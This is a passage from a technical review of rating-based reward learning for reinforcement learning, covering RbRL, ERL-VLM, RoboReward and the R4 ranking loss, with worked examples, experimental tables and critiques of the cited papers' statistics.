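Qᵢ = exp(−k(R̃ − bᵢ)(R̃ − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R̃ − bⱼ)(R̃ − bⱼ₊₁))

If R̃ lies inside class i, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. For every other class the exponent is zero or negative, so the class that contains R̃ is the most probable.

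Take three equal classes, with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, and a clip with R̃ = 0.5. The exponents are

Bad: −k(0.5 − 0)(0.5 − 0.333) = −0.083k

Neutral: −k(0.5 − 0.333)(0.5 − 0.667) = +0.028k

Good: −k(0.5 − 0.667)(0.5 − 1) = −0.083k

The parameter k describes how consistent the judge is. A low k allows for many ratings that don't match the return:

| k | Bad | Neutral | Good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
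| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

Dividing the probabilities of two neighbouring classes gives a simpler form:

ln(Qᵢ₊₁ / Qᵢ) = k · (bᵢ₊₂ − bᵢ) · (R̃ − bᵢ₊₁)

At the boundary between two classes, both are equally likely. Above it, the odds move towards the higher class at a rate that depends on k and the combined width of the two classes. With only two classes, the probability of the higher class follows the logistic curve that Chatterji and colleagues assume for yes-or-no feedback.

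In White and colleagues' formula, the lowest class is most probable at 0 and the highest at 1, although they write that every class is most probable at its midpoint. The classes in between do peak near their midpoints. A later method, R4, responds to the objection that the loss pulls returns towards class midpoints.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln Q for the class the judge chose, summed over all rated clips. If the judge rated the example clip "neutral", its loss at k = 10 is −ln 0.60 = 0.51. If the judge rated it "good", the loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.6, and the update raises the clip's predicted return.

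### Boundaries that follow the judge

The method sets the boundaries so that each class contains as many predicted returns as the judge gave ratings. Suppose the judge has rated ten clips, five as bad, three as neutral and two as good, and the network's normalised returns, in order, are

0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90, 1

The first boundary goes halfway between the fifth and sixth values, at 0.45, and the second goes halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.80. The boundaries only have to match the number of clips the judge put in each class, so the judge may have rated the clip at 0.50 bad. In that case, the loss pushes the clip's return down, and the boundaries move as training continues.

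This makes the method insensitive to how strict a judge is. If one judge calls two of the ten clips good and another calls six good, the same reward function can fit both sets of ratings, because only the boundaries between ratings differ. Drift remains a problem, and White and colleagues list fatigue and wandering attention as open challenges.

The same adjustment discards much of the absolute information that was supposed to distinguish ratings from preferences. The best clip so far always has a normalised return of 1, even if it is terrible, and the boundaries depend on the counts in each class, not on what the labels mean. When a judge calls two clips bad, the network learns mainly that they belong together at the lower end of the collection, not how far they fall short of what the judge wants.

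The loss also does not train the reward model to rank one good clip above another. White and colleagues concede that the learned reward may be less refined than one from preferences, and suggest using ratings for fast early learning and then preferences to refine the reward.

### More classes helped in one task and hurt in another

White and colleagues tested different numbers of rating classes on two simulated tasks, Walker (a two-legged body) and Quadruped (a four-legged one). A scripted judge divided the range of possible returns for a 50-step clip into equal classes and gave 1,000 ratings for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. Several reward networks predicted each clip's return, and the judge rated the clip for which their predictions differed most. The researchers compared this method with a preference learner from the B-Pref benchmark, whose scripted judge made no mistakes.

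On Walker, performance rose with the number of rating classes, and RbRL outperformed preference-based learning with five or six. On Quadruped, it outperformed preference-based learning with two or three classes and got worse with more. White and colleagues suspect that the evenly spaced boundaries between classes are the cause.

Two later papers from the same group make the pattern look less like a property of the tasks. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, ran the original method ten times with three to six classes and found the same trends. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two classes with six and got the opposite result on Quadruped. The table gives average returns, with Rose and colleagues' results at k = 1:

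| Task and source | 2 classes | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, Wu and colleagues | – | 633 | 606 | 723 | 798 |
| Walker, Rose and colleagues | 923 | – | – | – | 931 |
| Quadruped, Wu and colleagues | – | 454 | 308 | 228 | 200 |
| Quadruped, Rose and colleagues | 149 | – | – | – | 478 |

Six classes beat two on Quadruped at all five values of k that Rose and colleagues tried, although the uncertainty was large (478 ± 138 at k = 1). The best number of classes therefore probably depends on the training settings and the judge's thresholds as well as the task. More classes sometimes hurt performance, and Rose and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. The judge typically rates clips early in training, when the agent acts almost at random, so some classes receive very few clips.

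Too many classes can also make a human judge's ratings inconsistent. One of the researchers rated clips of a simulated cheetah using two to eight classes, three times for each number of classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues argue that people can attach a clear meaning to each class when there are only a few. The ratings came from a single expert, who may have distinguished seven classes more easily than a newcomer would.

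### Ratings and preferences from twenty people

White and colleagues then recruited 20 people who didn't know the tasks. Seven trained the cheetah to run, seven trained a simulated swimmer, and six taught a simulated hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips. The order of the two sessions was random, with a ten-minute break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and participants saw examples of good and bad behaviour beforehand. After they left, the agents continued to train, up to 4 million steps.

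Averaged over participants, the agents trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with preferences, or better. On the cheetah task the two were similar, partly because one person's ratings produced an agent that ended with a return below −10, while most others finished above 20. When White and colleagues looked only at the three best participants per task, ratings did consistently better, but this is weak evidence because they chose those three of seven after seeing the results. An expert from the research team also got better results with ratings, but in only one run per task.

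The researchers had no reward function for measuring the backflip. The hopper learned to flip from either kind of feedback, and the researchers thought the best flip learned from ratings looked closer to what they wanted.

The clearest difference between ratings and preferences was speed. Participants gave about 14 ratings per minute but 8.7 preferences, so each preference took around 60% longer. For the cheetah, it took more than twice as long, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. However, a preference covers two clips, so people judged about 17 clips per minute with preferences and 14 with ratings.

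Faster answers don't always provide more information, either. A two-class rating carries at most one bit, the same as a preference, and reaches that maximum only if both classes are equally common. If 90% of the clips are bad, the average rating carries at most 0.47 bits, so 14 ratings per minute give at most about 6.6 bits, fewer than the 8.7 bits that the preferences could carry. Ratings are therefore likely to have the smallest advantage early in training, when nearly all clips are bad.

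Participants also filled in a questionnaire after each session. They described giving preferences as more mentally demanding and difficult than giving ratings, and said it left them more insecure and discouraged. They believed they had done the task better with ratings, but they were evenly split on which they liked more. One participant liked preferences more because they were more challenging.

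This is useful evidence against the common assumption that people find comparisons easier than ratings, which was one reason Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons. But the evidence only covers a choice between good and bad. Sorting clips into six classes is more demanding, and the study didn't measure how much effort it took or how fast people did it.

### Tuning the method

Rose and colleagues examined eight settings of RbRL with scripted ratings. For the original formula, k = 1 gave the highest return in four of six combinations of task and number of classes, and they recommend keeping k near 1.

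That is surprisingly low, since the table above shows the model hardly distinguishing the classes at k = 1. The size of the updates suggests why it can work. Suppose there are two classes with a boundary at 0.5, and the judge has rated two clips as good. The network puts one at 0.6, on the right side, and the other at 0.4. The slope of the loss is k(1 − Q), where Q is the probability of "good":

| k | Pull on the clip at 0.6 | Pull on the clip at 0.4 |
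| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 49.7 |

With k = 50, clips whose predictions contradict their ratings dominate the training, including any that the judge rated by mistake. With k = 1, all clips influence the training about equally, so correct ratings of similar clips outweigh a few wrong ones. But the scripted ratings in these tests contained no random mistakes, so the tests don't show whether low values of k help for this reason.

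Rose and colleagues also tried a class-probability formula based on the squared distance from R̃ to the middle of each class. It is identical to the original when all classes are equally wide, but otherwise it shifts the point at which two classes are equally likely. With one boundary at 0.8, the midpoints are 0.4 and 0.9, so the new formula favours "good" above 0.65, even though the boundary is meant to match the judge's proportions. The new formula gave steadier results when the researchers changed the scripted judge's thresholds, but it didn't consistently outperform the original.

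The other tests covered ordinary neural network settings. The recommended version has two hidden layers, a different activation function and optimiser, and dropout, which randomly switches off 5% of the network's units during training. Changing the activation function alone raised the cheetah's return with two classes from 130 to almost 300.

These gains are hard to interpret because the baseline varies so much between tests. With two classes and the original formula, the cheetah's return was 130 in the activation test, 481 at k = 1 in the test of k, and 584 without dropout in the dropout test. The researchers ran most settings only a handful of times, chose the settings on the same three tasks they used to evaluate them, and describe the paper as work in progress. The evidence is stronger that RbRL is sensitive to its settings, which makes it harder to use for someone who has a few hundred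 human ratings and can't collect a new set for each trial.

### Keeping the policy away from low-rated clips

In the original method, a rated clip is used only to train the reward function. Wu and colleagues also use it to update the policy directly, reasoning that a clip rated "very bad" shows the agent what not to do. A preference can't be used this way, because the less preferred clip may still be good.

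Their method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the states and actions in each class, and another to those of the current policy. It measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and rewards the policy for being different from the low-rated classes. The weights halve from class to class, from 1 for the lowest to 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The highest class is left out. (As printed, the update subtracts the divergence, which would normally pull the policy towards the bad clips. The text describes the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

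Wu and colleagues compared this version with ordinary RbRL on six simulated tasks with three to six classes. The average return was higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons and fell only on Quadruped and a finger-spinning task, both with three classes. The biggest reported gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, looks like a copying error because its return of 742.05 ± 50.99 is identical to the figure for Walker with four classes. Otherwise, the gains were largest for the cheetah, from 163 to 261 with three classes, while many others were small compared with the variation between runs.

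A single bell curve can describe a class badly. If half the low-rated clips show a robot falling to the left and half show it falling to the right, the curve is centred on a robot standing upright, and the extra term may discourage standing. The term also discourages the behaviour in good clips just below the top class, though with a small weight. The learned reward has to outweigh these effects.

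### Ratings from a vision-language model

At 14 ratings a minute, 10,000 ratings would take one person about 12 hours. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that accepts images and text. The paper's method, ERL-VLM, prompts the model to analyse what the images show about the task and then give a rating based on that analysis.

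In three simulated robot-arm tasks, the model rated single images, with the robot removed to make the object easier to see. In simulated household tasks, such as picking up a mug, it rated each step in a sequence of images. ERL-VLM therefore mostly avoids having to divide one score among many steps, but a rating for a single image can't reflect how the agent reached that state.

Luu and colleagues found that ordinary RbRL was unstable with these ratings because "bad" ratings vastly outnumber the others early in training. Some training batches contain only "bad" clips, so the method can't set sensible boundaries between classes. The imbalance also tends to make the reward network predict the most common class for everything. They therefore ensure that each batch includes clips from every class, and weight the classes in the loss according to their frequency. Neither remedy helps until the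 agent has produced at least one clip worth a higher rating.

The other problem is wrong ratings. For these, they replace cross-entropy with the mean absolute error between the predicted class probabilities and the label. If Q is the probability of the class the model chose, the two losses are

Cross-entropy: −ln Q

Mean absolute error: (1 − Q) + (1 − Q) = 2(1 − Q)

The first (1 − Q) comes from the chosen class and the second from all the others together. As Q approaches zero, cross-entropy grows without limit, while the absolute error never exceeds 2. Compared with cross-entropy, the new loss multiplies each clip's influence on the network by 2Q. A label that the network gives a probability of 0.02 therefore loses almost all its influence, while one at 0.8 gains some. The risk is that correct labels also lose influence when the network still gives them a low probability, as it might with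 the first good ratings for a new way of doing the task.

In tests that removed one remedy at a time, the new loss made the largest difference. This is somewhat puzzling because the paper's class-probability formula has no k, which amounts to k = 1. With three equal classes, Q then always lies between 0.22 and 0.43, so the least credible label would still have about half as much influence as the most credible one. Label smoothing, which Liu and colleagues adapted to noisy scores, didn't help.

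The number of classes mattered here too. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where success is obvious from the picture, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open. Four classes did worse on both tasks, probably because the model's ratings became less consistent.

### A model that repeats its mistakes

To check the ratings, Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate the same expert attempts ten times and compared its good and bad ratings with whether the task was complete at that moment. They left out the middle rating where there was one.

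| Task | Ratings that matched task success |
| --- | --- |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 90% ± 4.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 65% ± 3.8 |
| Pushing a ball into a goal | 66.8% ± 3.7 |

These figures measure agreement with the simulator, not with human judges. Luu and colleagues take the small variation between repeats as a sign that the inconsistencies are minor. But the model is wrong about a third of the time on each repeat, so it is probably making many of the same mistakes each time, and averaging its answers would remove few of them.

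The agents nevertheless learned well. With the same number of queries, ERL-VLM outperformed all the other methods based on vision-language models in six of seven groups of tasks, over three runs each. One of those methods, which used pairwise preferences from Gemini, matched ERL-VLM on the drawer task but nearly failed on the household tasks, where the budget allowed only about 75 queries for each of the 20 tasks. For picking up and placing objects, ERL-VLM even outperformed training on the simulator's own reward, which the agent receives only when it succeeds.

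Luu and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations per task on a real robot arm and used Gemini's ratings to learn a reward from them. The resulting policy opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 23% for a policy that copied the demonstrations and 37% for one trained with a reward only at the end of each demonstration.

### Progress scores for real robots

ERL-VLM trains a new reward function for each set of tasks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) instead trains one model to score videos of many robots doing many tasks. The model takes the instruction and a video of the whole attempt, and outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

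They chose this scale after a test in simulation. Agents trained with a learned five-step progress score improved almost as fast as agents with the true reward, and a continuous score was no better. A learned pass-or-fail score worked much worse. This fits Burchfiel and colleagues' finding that rounding scores to five levels does limited damage.

Most public robot videos show successes, so there were few low scores to learn from. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues created failures from successful videos by cutting a video off before the robot finished, or by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. Other AI models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. With added videos from RoboArena, where people had scored real successes and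 failures, the training set had about 45,000 examples. Without the artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

On a test set of 2,831 attempts, the larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.67 points. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

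| Model | Average error, all tests | Average error, RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters, without the extra training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The RoboArena column is the better measure of agreement with people. For the other videos, a person saw the score that came with each example and confirmed or rejected it, and the researchers discarded the rejected examples. People are more likely to accept a suggested score than to choose it themselves, and discarding disputed cases makes the test easier. GPT-5 mini also helped create and check many of these scores, which may explain why it comes second overall but falls behind the untrained Qwen model on RoboArena. All the general-purpose models date from 2025, so current ones may rank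 differently.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks it hadn't practised. A person's pass-or-fail judgements provided the comparison. Success rates come from 20 attempts each:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
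| Person | 75% | 90% |

The two models rank in the same order as on the benchmark. In the simulated tasks, too, score accuracy correlated with policy quality, at 0.83. The gap between RoboReward and the person is five attempts out of 20 on one task and two on the other, so its true size is uncertain. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so a person had to judge at least 86 attempts, which is tedious but feasible. An automatic judge saves much more work when a robot has hundreds of tasks to learn.

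The agent receives RoboReward's score as a reward at the end of the attempt, without any inference about individual steps. This works better for short attempts than for long ones, and Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues name longer tasks with several stages as a direction for future work. Their scoring rules also depend only on the final state, so an arm that hangs a cup on its hook after banging the table would get a 5, although a person watching might give it a much lower score.

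Researchers are also still developing methods that use comparisons. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites two other projects from the same year: Robometer, which trains general-purpose robot reward models by comparing trajectories, and VLM-AR3L, which uses vision-language models for both absolute and relative rewards.

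## Treating ratings as ranks: the R4 method

A judge may call two trajectories "neutral" even though one is clearly better. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor argue in *Reward Learning Through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (ICML 2026) that White and colleagues' loss then pulls both predicted returns towards the midpoint of the class, so training can rule out the judge's true reward function. Their alternative, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), uses only the order of the ratings.

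### A loss that can exclude the true reward

Take three classes of equal width, k = 10 and two trajectories that the judge has rated neutral. Their true returns, on White and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, are 0.4 and 0.6. The loss for each is −ln Q, where Q is the predicted probability of "neutral":

| Predicted returns | Loss, first trajectory | Loss, second trajectory | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
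| 0.4 and 0.6 (the truth) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.01 |

A network that treats the two as equally good gets a lower loss than one that predicts their true returns. In the lowest and highest classes, the loss pulls predictions towards 0 and 1 instead of the midpoint, but still shrinks the differences within a class.

White and colleagues' boundaries move with the predictions, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose six trajectories have true returns of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with two in each class. Predicting the true returns puts the boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7 and gives a total loss of 2.02. If the network instead predicts 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, the boundaries move to 0.25 and 0.75 and the loss falls to 1.11.

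*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) separately objects that the cross-entropy loss ignores the order of the classes, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This is true of an ordinary classifier, which can give each class any probability. But White and colleagues compute all the class probabilities from one predicted return, so the loss is higher for larger mistakes. With five equal classes and k = 10, a predicted return of 0.7 falls in the fourth class. The loss is 1.3 if the judge chose the third class and 4.5 if the judge chose the first.

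### From ratings to ranks

R4 numbers the n classes from 0 for the worst to n − 1 for the best. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws one trajectory at random from each class.
2. The reward network predicts the return of each.
3. A sorting algorithm ranks the predicted returns from 0 to n − 1.
4. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.
5. The program adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

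A single draw is an unreliable guide, so the program combines 64 draws in each adjustment.

For example, suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 (neutral, good and bad), and the network predicts returns of 2.0, 4.0 and 2.4. The ranks are 0, 2 and 1, so the network has the neutral and bad trajectories the wrong way round:

loss = [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

Ordinary ranks can't show the network how to improve. Raising the neutral trajectory's return from 2.0 to 2.3 leaves all three ranks unchanged, so the slope of the loss is zero. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, from an algorithm by Blondel and colleagues (2020), which change gradually when two returns are close. If two trajectories compete for ranks 0 and 1 and the third is far ahead, the one with the higher return gets a soft rank of

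½ + gap / (2s), up to a maximum of 1

and the other gets the rest. The smoothing strength s is 1 in the main experiments. The table shows what happens as the neutral trajectory overtakes the bad one:

| Neutral return minus bad return | Ordinary ranks | Loss | Soft ranks | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.33 |
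| 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

In the first row, a small change in the returns still has no effect on the loss, so the network learns nothing from a draw in which it is wrong by a wide margin. R4 also penalises large predicted rewards, which probably helps by keeping the gaps small enough for the soft ranks to change when the returns do. On a simulated task in which a cart balances two linked poles, 83% of runs with s between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

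Two trajectories from the same class never appear in the same draw, so the loss doesn't push their returns together. Like the earlier loss, however, it doesn't teach the network which of the two is better.

As in Luu and colleagues' batches, every draw includes every class, so the few good trajectories early in training keep their influence. However, if only one trajectory has the top rating, it appears in every draw, and if the judge misrated it, every draw repeats the mistake.

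Kharyal and colleagues also list having no class boundaries to specify as an advantage of R4, but the earlier method already calculates its boundaries from the data. In practice, R4 therefore replaces one setting, k, with another, s.

### What "complete" and "minimal" mean

Call a reward function consistent with the ratings if, whenever one trajectory has a higher rating than another, it also has a higher return. Proposition 1 states that the judge's true reward function always minimises R4's loss, but doesn't always minimise the earlier one. Theorem 1 goes further:

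a reward function is consistent ⇔ it minimises R4's loss

The set of solutions is "complete" because it includes every consistent reward function, and "minimal" because it includes no others.

The proof has two directions. If a reward function is consistent, the returns in any draw rise with the ratings, so the ranks are 0, 1, …, n − 1, matching the ratings, and the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every draw, every rank equals its rating, so the returns in each draw are in the right order. Any two trajectories from different classes appear together in some draw, so the whole collection is in the right order.

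A minimal set can still be very large. Take the three trajectories from the least-squares example, with feature sums (3, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 2), and suppose the judge rates them good, neutral and bad. All these weights are consistent:

| Weights | Return of "good" | Return of "neutral" | Return of "bad" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, −1), the truth | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (5, 2) | 17 | 10 | 9 |

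The second feature is harmful under the true weights, irrelevant under (1, 0) and desirable under (5, 2). Kharyal and colleagues are right that no other loss could narrow the set without further assumptions, because the order of the ratings gives no more information. But a planner that used (5, 2) would seek out a feature the judge dislikes. Exact scores of 5, 4 and 0 would have determined the weights. The theorem also doesn't limit how much return the learned policy might lose, whereas the theorems of El Asri and colleagues and of Burchfiel and colleagues do.

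### When the judge misplaces a trajectory

Theorem 1 assumes that the judge has a fixed reward function, that every trajectory is in the class where its true return belongs, that the network can represent the judge's reward function, and that the sorting algorithm gives exact ranks.

The last assumption conflicts with training, which needs gradients that exact ranks don't provide. Theorem 2 relaxes it by allowing each rank to be wrong by less than (√(2n) − 2) / (n − 2), which is 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. No continuous ranking can meet this condition for all returns. When one return overtakes another, their true ranks suddenly swap, so a rank that changes gradually must be wrong by at least a half on one side of the tie. This matters little in practice, since the condition can still hold for reward functions that separate the classes clearly, and scaling up all the rewards widens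 the gaps.

Errors by the judge are more serious. If the judge rates a trajectory with a true return of 5 as neutral and one with a true return of 4 as good, the true reward function is inconsistent with the ratings. If the network is flexible enough to reproduce the wrong order, the true function no longer minimises the loss, so the guarantee fails after a single misordered pair.

Kharyal and colleagues analyse noisy ratings separately. Let c be the rating of a trajectory, μ its average if the judge could rate the trajectory many times, and R̂ the predicted rank. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

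average of (R̂ − c)² = (R̂ − μ)² + variance of c

The network can't change the variance, so the best predicted rank is the average rating, μ. For example, if a judge rates a good trajectory 2 in 60% of cases and 1 in the rest, μ is 1.6. If the judge rates a neutral one 1 in 60% of cases, 0 in 20% and 2 in 20%, μ is 1. The averages put the two trajectories in the right order, even though single ratings sometimes reverse it. A bias is harmful only if it gives worse trajectories higher average ratings than better ones.

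In practice, each trajectory usually gets one rating, so errors can average out only across trajectories that the network treats as similar. Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis also ignores how R4 draws trajectories. Suppose 5 of 100 trajectories are good and 50 are neutral, and the judge rates a tenth of the neutral ones as good. The top class then contains 5 good and 5 neutral trajectories, so half the draws from it are mislabeled.

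The noise test used the double-pendulum task, where R4 and the earlier method perform similarly with perfect ratings. A program moved a chosen share of the trajectories up or down by one rating class, with equal probability. R4 with 80% of the ratings moved did about as well as the earlier method with 10% moved.

That is a large difference, but 80% noise of this kind is milder than it sounds. For two trajectories from neighbouring classes in the middle of the scale, it reverses the order 16% of the time and creates a tie another 16%. It never reverses the order of trajectories two or more classes apart, and it doesn't change the average rating for the middle classes. The test doesn't include judges who occasionally rate an excellent attempt as terrible or judges whose mistakes all go in one direction.

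### Classes that change during training

Because an agent's first attempts are nearly all poor, R4 starts with narrow classes for poor attempts and merges them later. In simulated walking, the scripted judge began with 16 classes, 8 of them for returns below 100. After 40 ratings it switched to 10 classes, with 3 below 100. The judge can also add a class when an attempt falls outside the existing range.

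The loss makes it easy to merge classes because it depends only on their order. After a merger, the program renumbers the classes and stops comparing trajectories that are now in the same class. In a test on Reacher, where a simulated arm moves its tip to a target, R4's results stayed consistent as the number of classes changed, while the earlier method's results varied considerably.

Kharyal and colleagues compare the changing classes to how people adjust their standards over time, known as response shift in studies of cancer patients' quality of life. But changing the classes doesn't correct ratings a judge gave under older standards.

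### Does the new loss train better agents?

The offline experiments compare the two losses most directly, because both methods learned from the same kind of fixed collection of trajectories, with equal numbers in each class. The trajectories came from an agent that had trained on the true reward, and a scripted judge sorted them into four classes, or six for HalfCheetah. New agents then trained with the learned rewards, five times per task. The table gives their final returns under the true reward, and its last column compares the areas under the learning curves, which measure how quickly the agents improved.

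| Task | R4 | Earlier method | p-value, final return | p-value, learning speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 had the better average on every measure. Each task has one significant difference at the 0.05 level, but the Reacher difference is no longer significant after correcting for testing two measures per task.

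In the online experiments, the agents collected ratings while they learned six simulated tasks. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the earlier rating method and three methods that learn from pairwise preferences: PEBBLE, SURF, which adds artificially altered training data, and QPA, which asks about the agent's most recent behaviour. Every method got the same number of answers from a scripted judge, although a preference requires the judge to assess two trajectories and a rating only one. These are the average final returns over five runs:

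| Task | R4 | Earlier rating method | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

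Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 achieved significantly higher final returns than all four other methods on four of the six tasks, all except the two with the quadruped. But their p-values for final returns are consistent with about 50 observations per method, not five runs. The tests probably counted several episodes from each run as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The p-values for learning speed are consistent with five runs. The paper claims that R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods on three tasks, but the humanoid task is the only one where all four p-values are below the paper's corrected threshold of 0.0125.

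The earlier method also did much worse on Walker than in Wu and colleagues' tests, with an average return for walking of 77 compared with more than 600. Kharyal and colleagues trained for one million steps on this task, a quarter as many as White and colleagues, and the methods may have had different numbers of ratings. Since Rose and colleagues found the earlier method sensitive to its settings, some of R4's lead may come from poor tuning of the earlier method.

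Besides using a different loss, R4 collected more feedback early in training and chose a third of its trajectories from the 30% with the highest predicted returns, with the rest coming from the remainder. With both techniques removed, R4 performed about as well on two of three tasks, and with either one it performed about as well on all three. The other methods did about the same or worse when given R4's schedule and selection rule. However, these tests didn't remove R4's narrow early classes. A rating on a 16-class scale can also carry up to four bits, while a preference carries one, so richer feedback may explain part of R4's advantage over methods that use preferences.

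R4's rewards didn't always rank trajectories better than its competitors' did. Kharyal and colleagues measured how well each reward function's ranking of trajectories from training agreed with the true reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1. R4 had the best agreement on walking (0.72) and on the humanoid (0.63). On the running cheetah, R4 scored only 0.60 and PEBBLE 0.88, yet R4's cheetah had a much higher final return. In El Asri and colleagues' dialogue experiment, too, the reward function with the best ranking didn't produce the best policy.

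### Ratings from eight people

The human study had eight participants, seven of whom had a background in computing or AI. Seven of the eight rated 159 clips of Reacher, and six rated 115 clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The Reacher clips lasted 50 steps and the Hopper clips up to 200, because 50 steps were too few to judge hopping. The clips came from agents at various stages of training.

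Participants could replay clips, skip any they were unsure about and choose their own number of classes. If someone had already used 0 for the worst clip and then saw a worse one, they could rate it −1. On average, they used 6.2 classes for Reacher and 6.6 for Hopper, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 between people.

People often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the simulator's reward, which a scripted judge wouldn't do. Some of these differences may reflect preferences rather than mistakes. For example, the instructions told participants to favour slow, controlled movements in Reacher, and people could reasonably differ in how much weight to give speed. But the instructions described better and worse kinds of behaviour, and participants could skip the hardest clips, so their ratings were probably more consistent than those of people without such help.

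For each participant, the researchers trained reward functions on 100 randomly chosen ratings and repeated the training five times:

| Task | R4, final return | Earlier method, final return | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 also learned significantly faster on both tasks. It did slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones. The results with human ratings are the best evidence that R4 works with inconsistent judges, because the errors and disagreements are real.

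With a hundred ratings, R4 beat the earlier method on Reacher, but its policies were still poor in absolute terms. The clips that people rated had an average simulator return of −13.3, and the agents trained on those ratings scored lower. The Hopper figures don't allow the same comparison, because the clips showed at most 200 steps of episodes that could last 1,000.

The conference summary of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes the rating task as easy and low-stress for participants. The researchers added the workload questionnaire partway through the study, so the first three participants didn't complete it. No participants gave pairwise preferences, so the answers can't show whether rating on a six-class scale is easier than choosing between two clips.

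Kharyal and colleagues released the clips with each person's original ratings and the simulator's returns. They left the ratings on each person's own scale, so a 4 may be one person's highest rating and another's middle one.

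## How reliably people score behaviour

Least-squares methods assume that a judge's errors average to zero, while R4 and the method of Liu and colleagues mainly need the judge to get the order right. Most experiments so far have used scripted judges, so they don't test whether people meet these requirements. Few experiments with human judges ask for scores of whole trajectories, so much of the evidence about people comes from related tasks, such as rating a robot's individual moves or estimating distances.

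### When comparing beats scoring

If people compared two items by privately scoring both and reporting which was higher, a comparison could never contain more information than the two scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people really compare this way. In their model, a score is the item's true quality w plus noise, while a comparison reveals only the sign of a noisy difference:

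score of item j = wⱼ + noise with standard deviation σc

answer for items j and k = sign(wⱼ − wₖ + noise with standard deviation σo)

Both kinds of noise average to zero. Suppose n answers are spread evenly over d items, or over all pairs of them. Theorem 1 then gives the average squared error per item for the best possible estimator in the worst case:

Scores: dσc² / n

Comparisons: between 0.0008κ · dσo² / n and (5/κ²) · dσo² / n

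Here κ = Φ(2B/σo) · (1 − Φ(2B/σo)), where every quality is within B of zero. κ is at most 1/4. It is small when items differ greatly compared with the noise, because people then give the same answer every time, which doesn't show how large the difference is.

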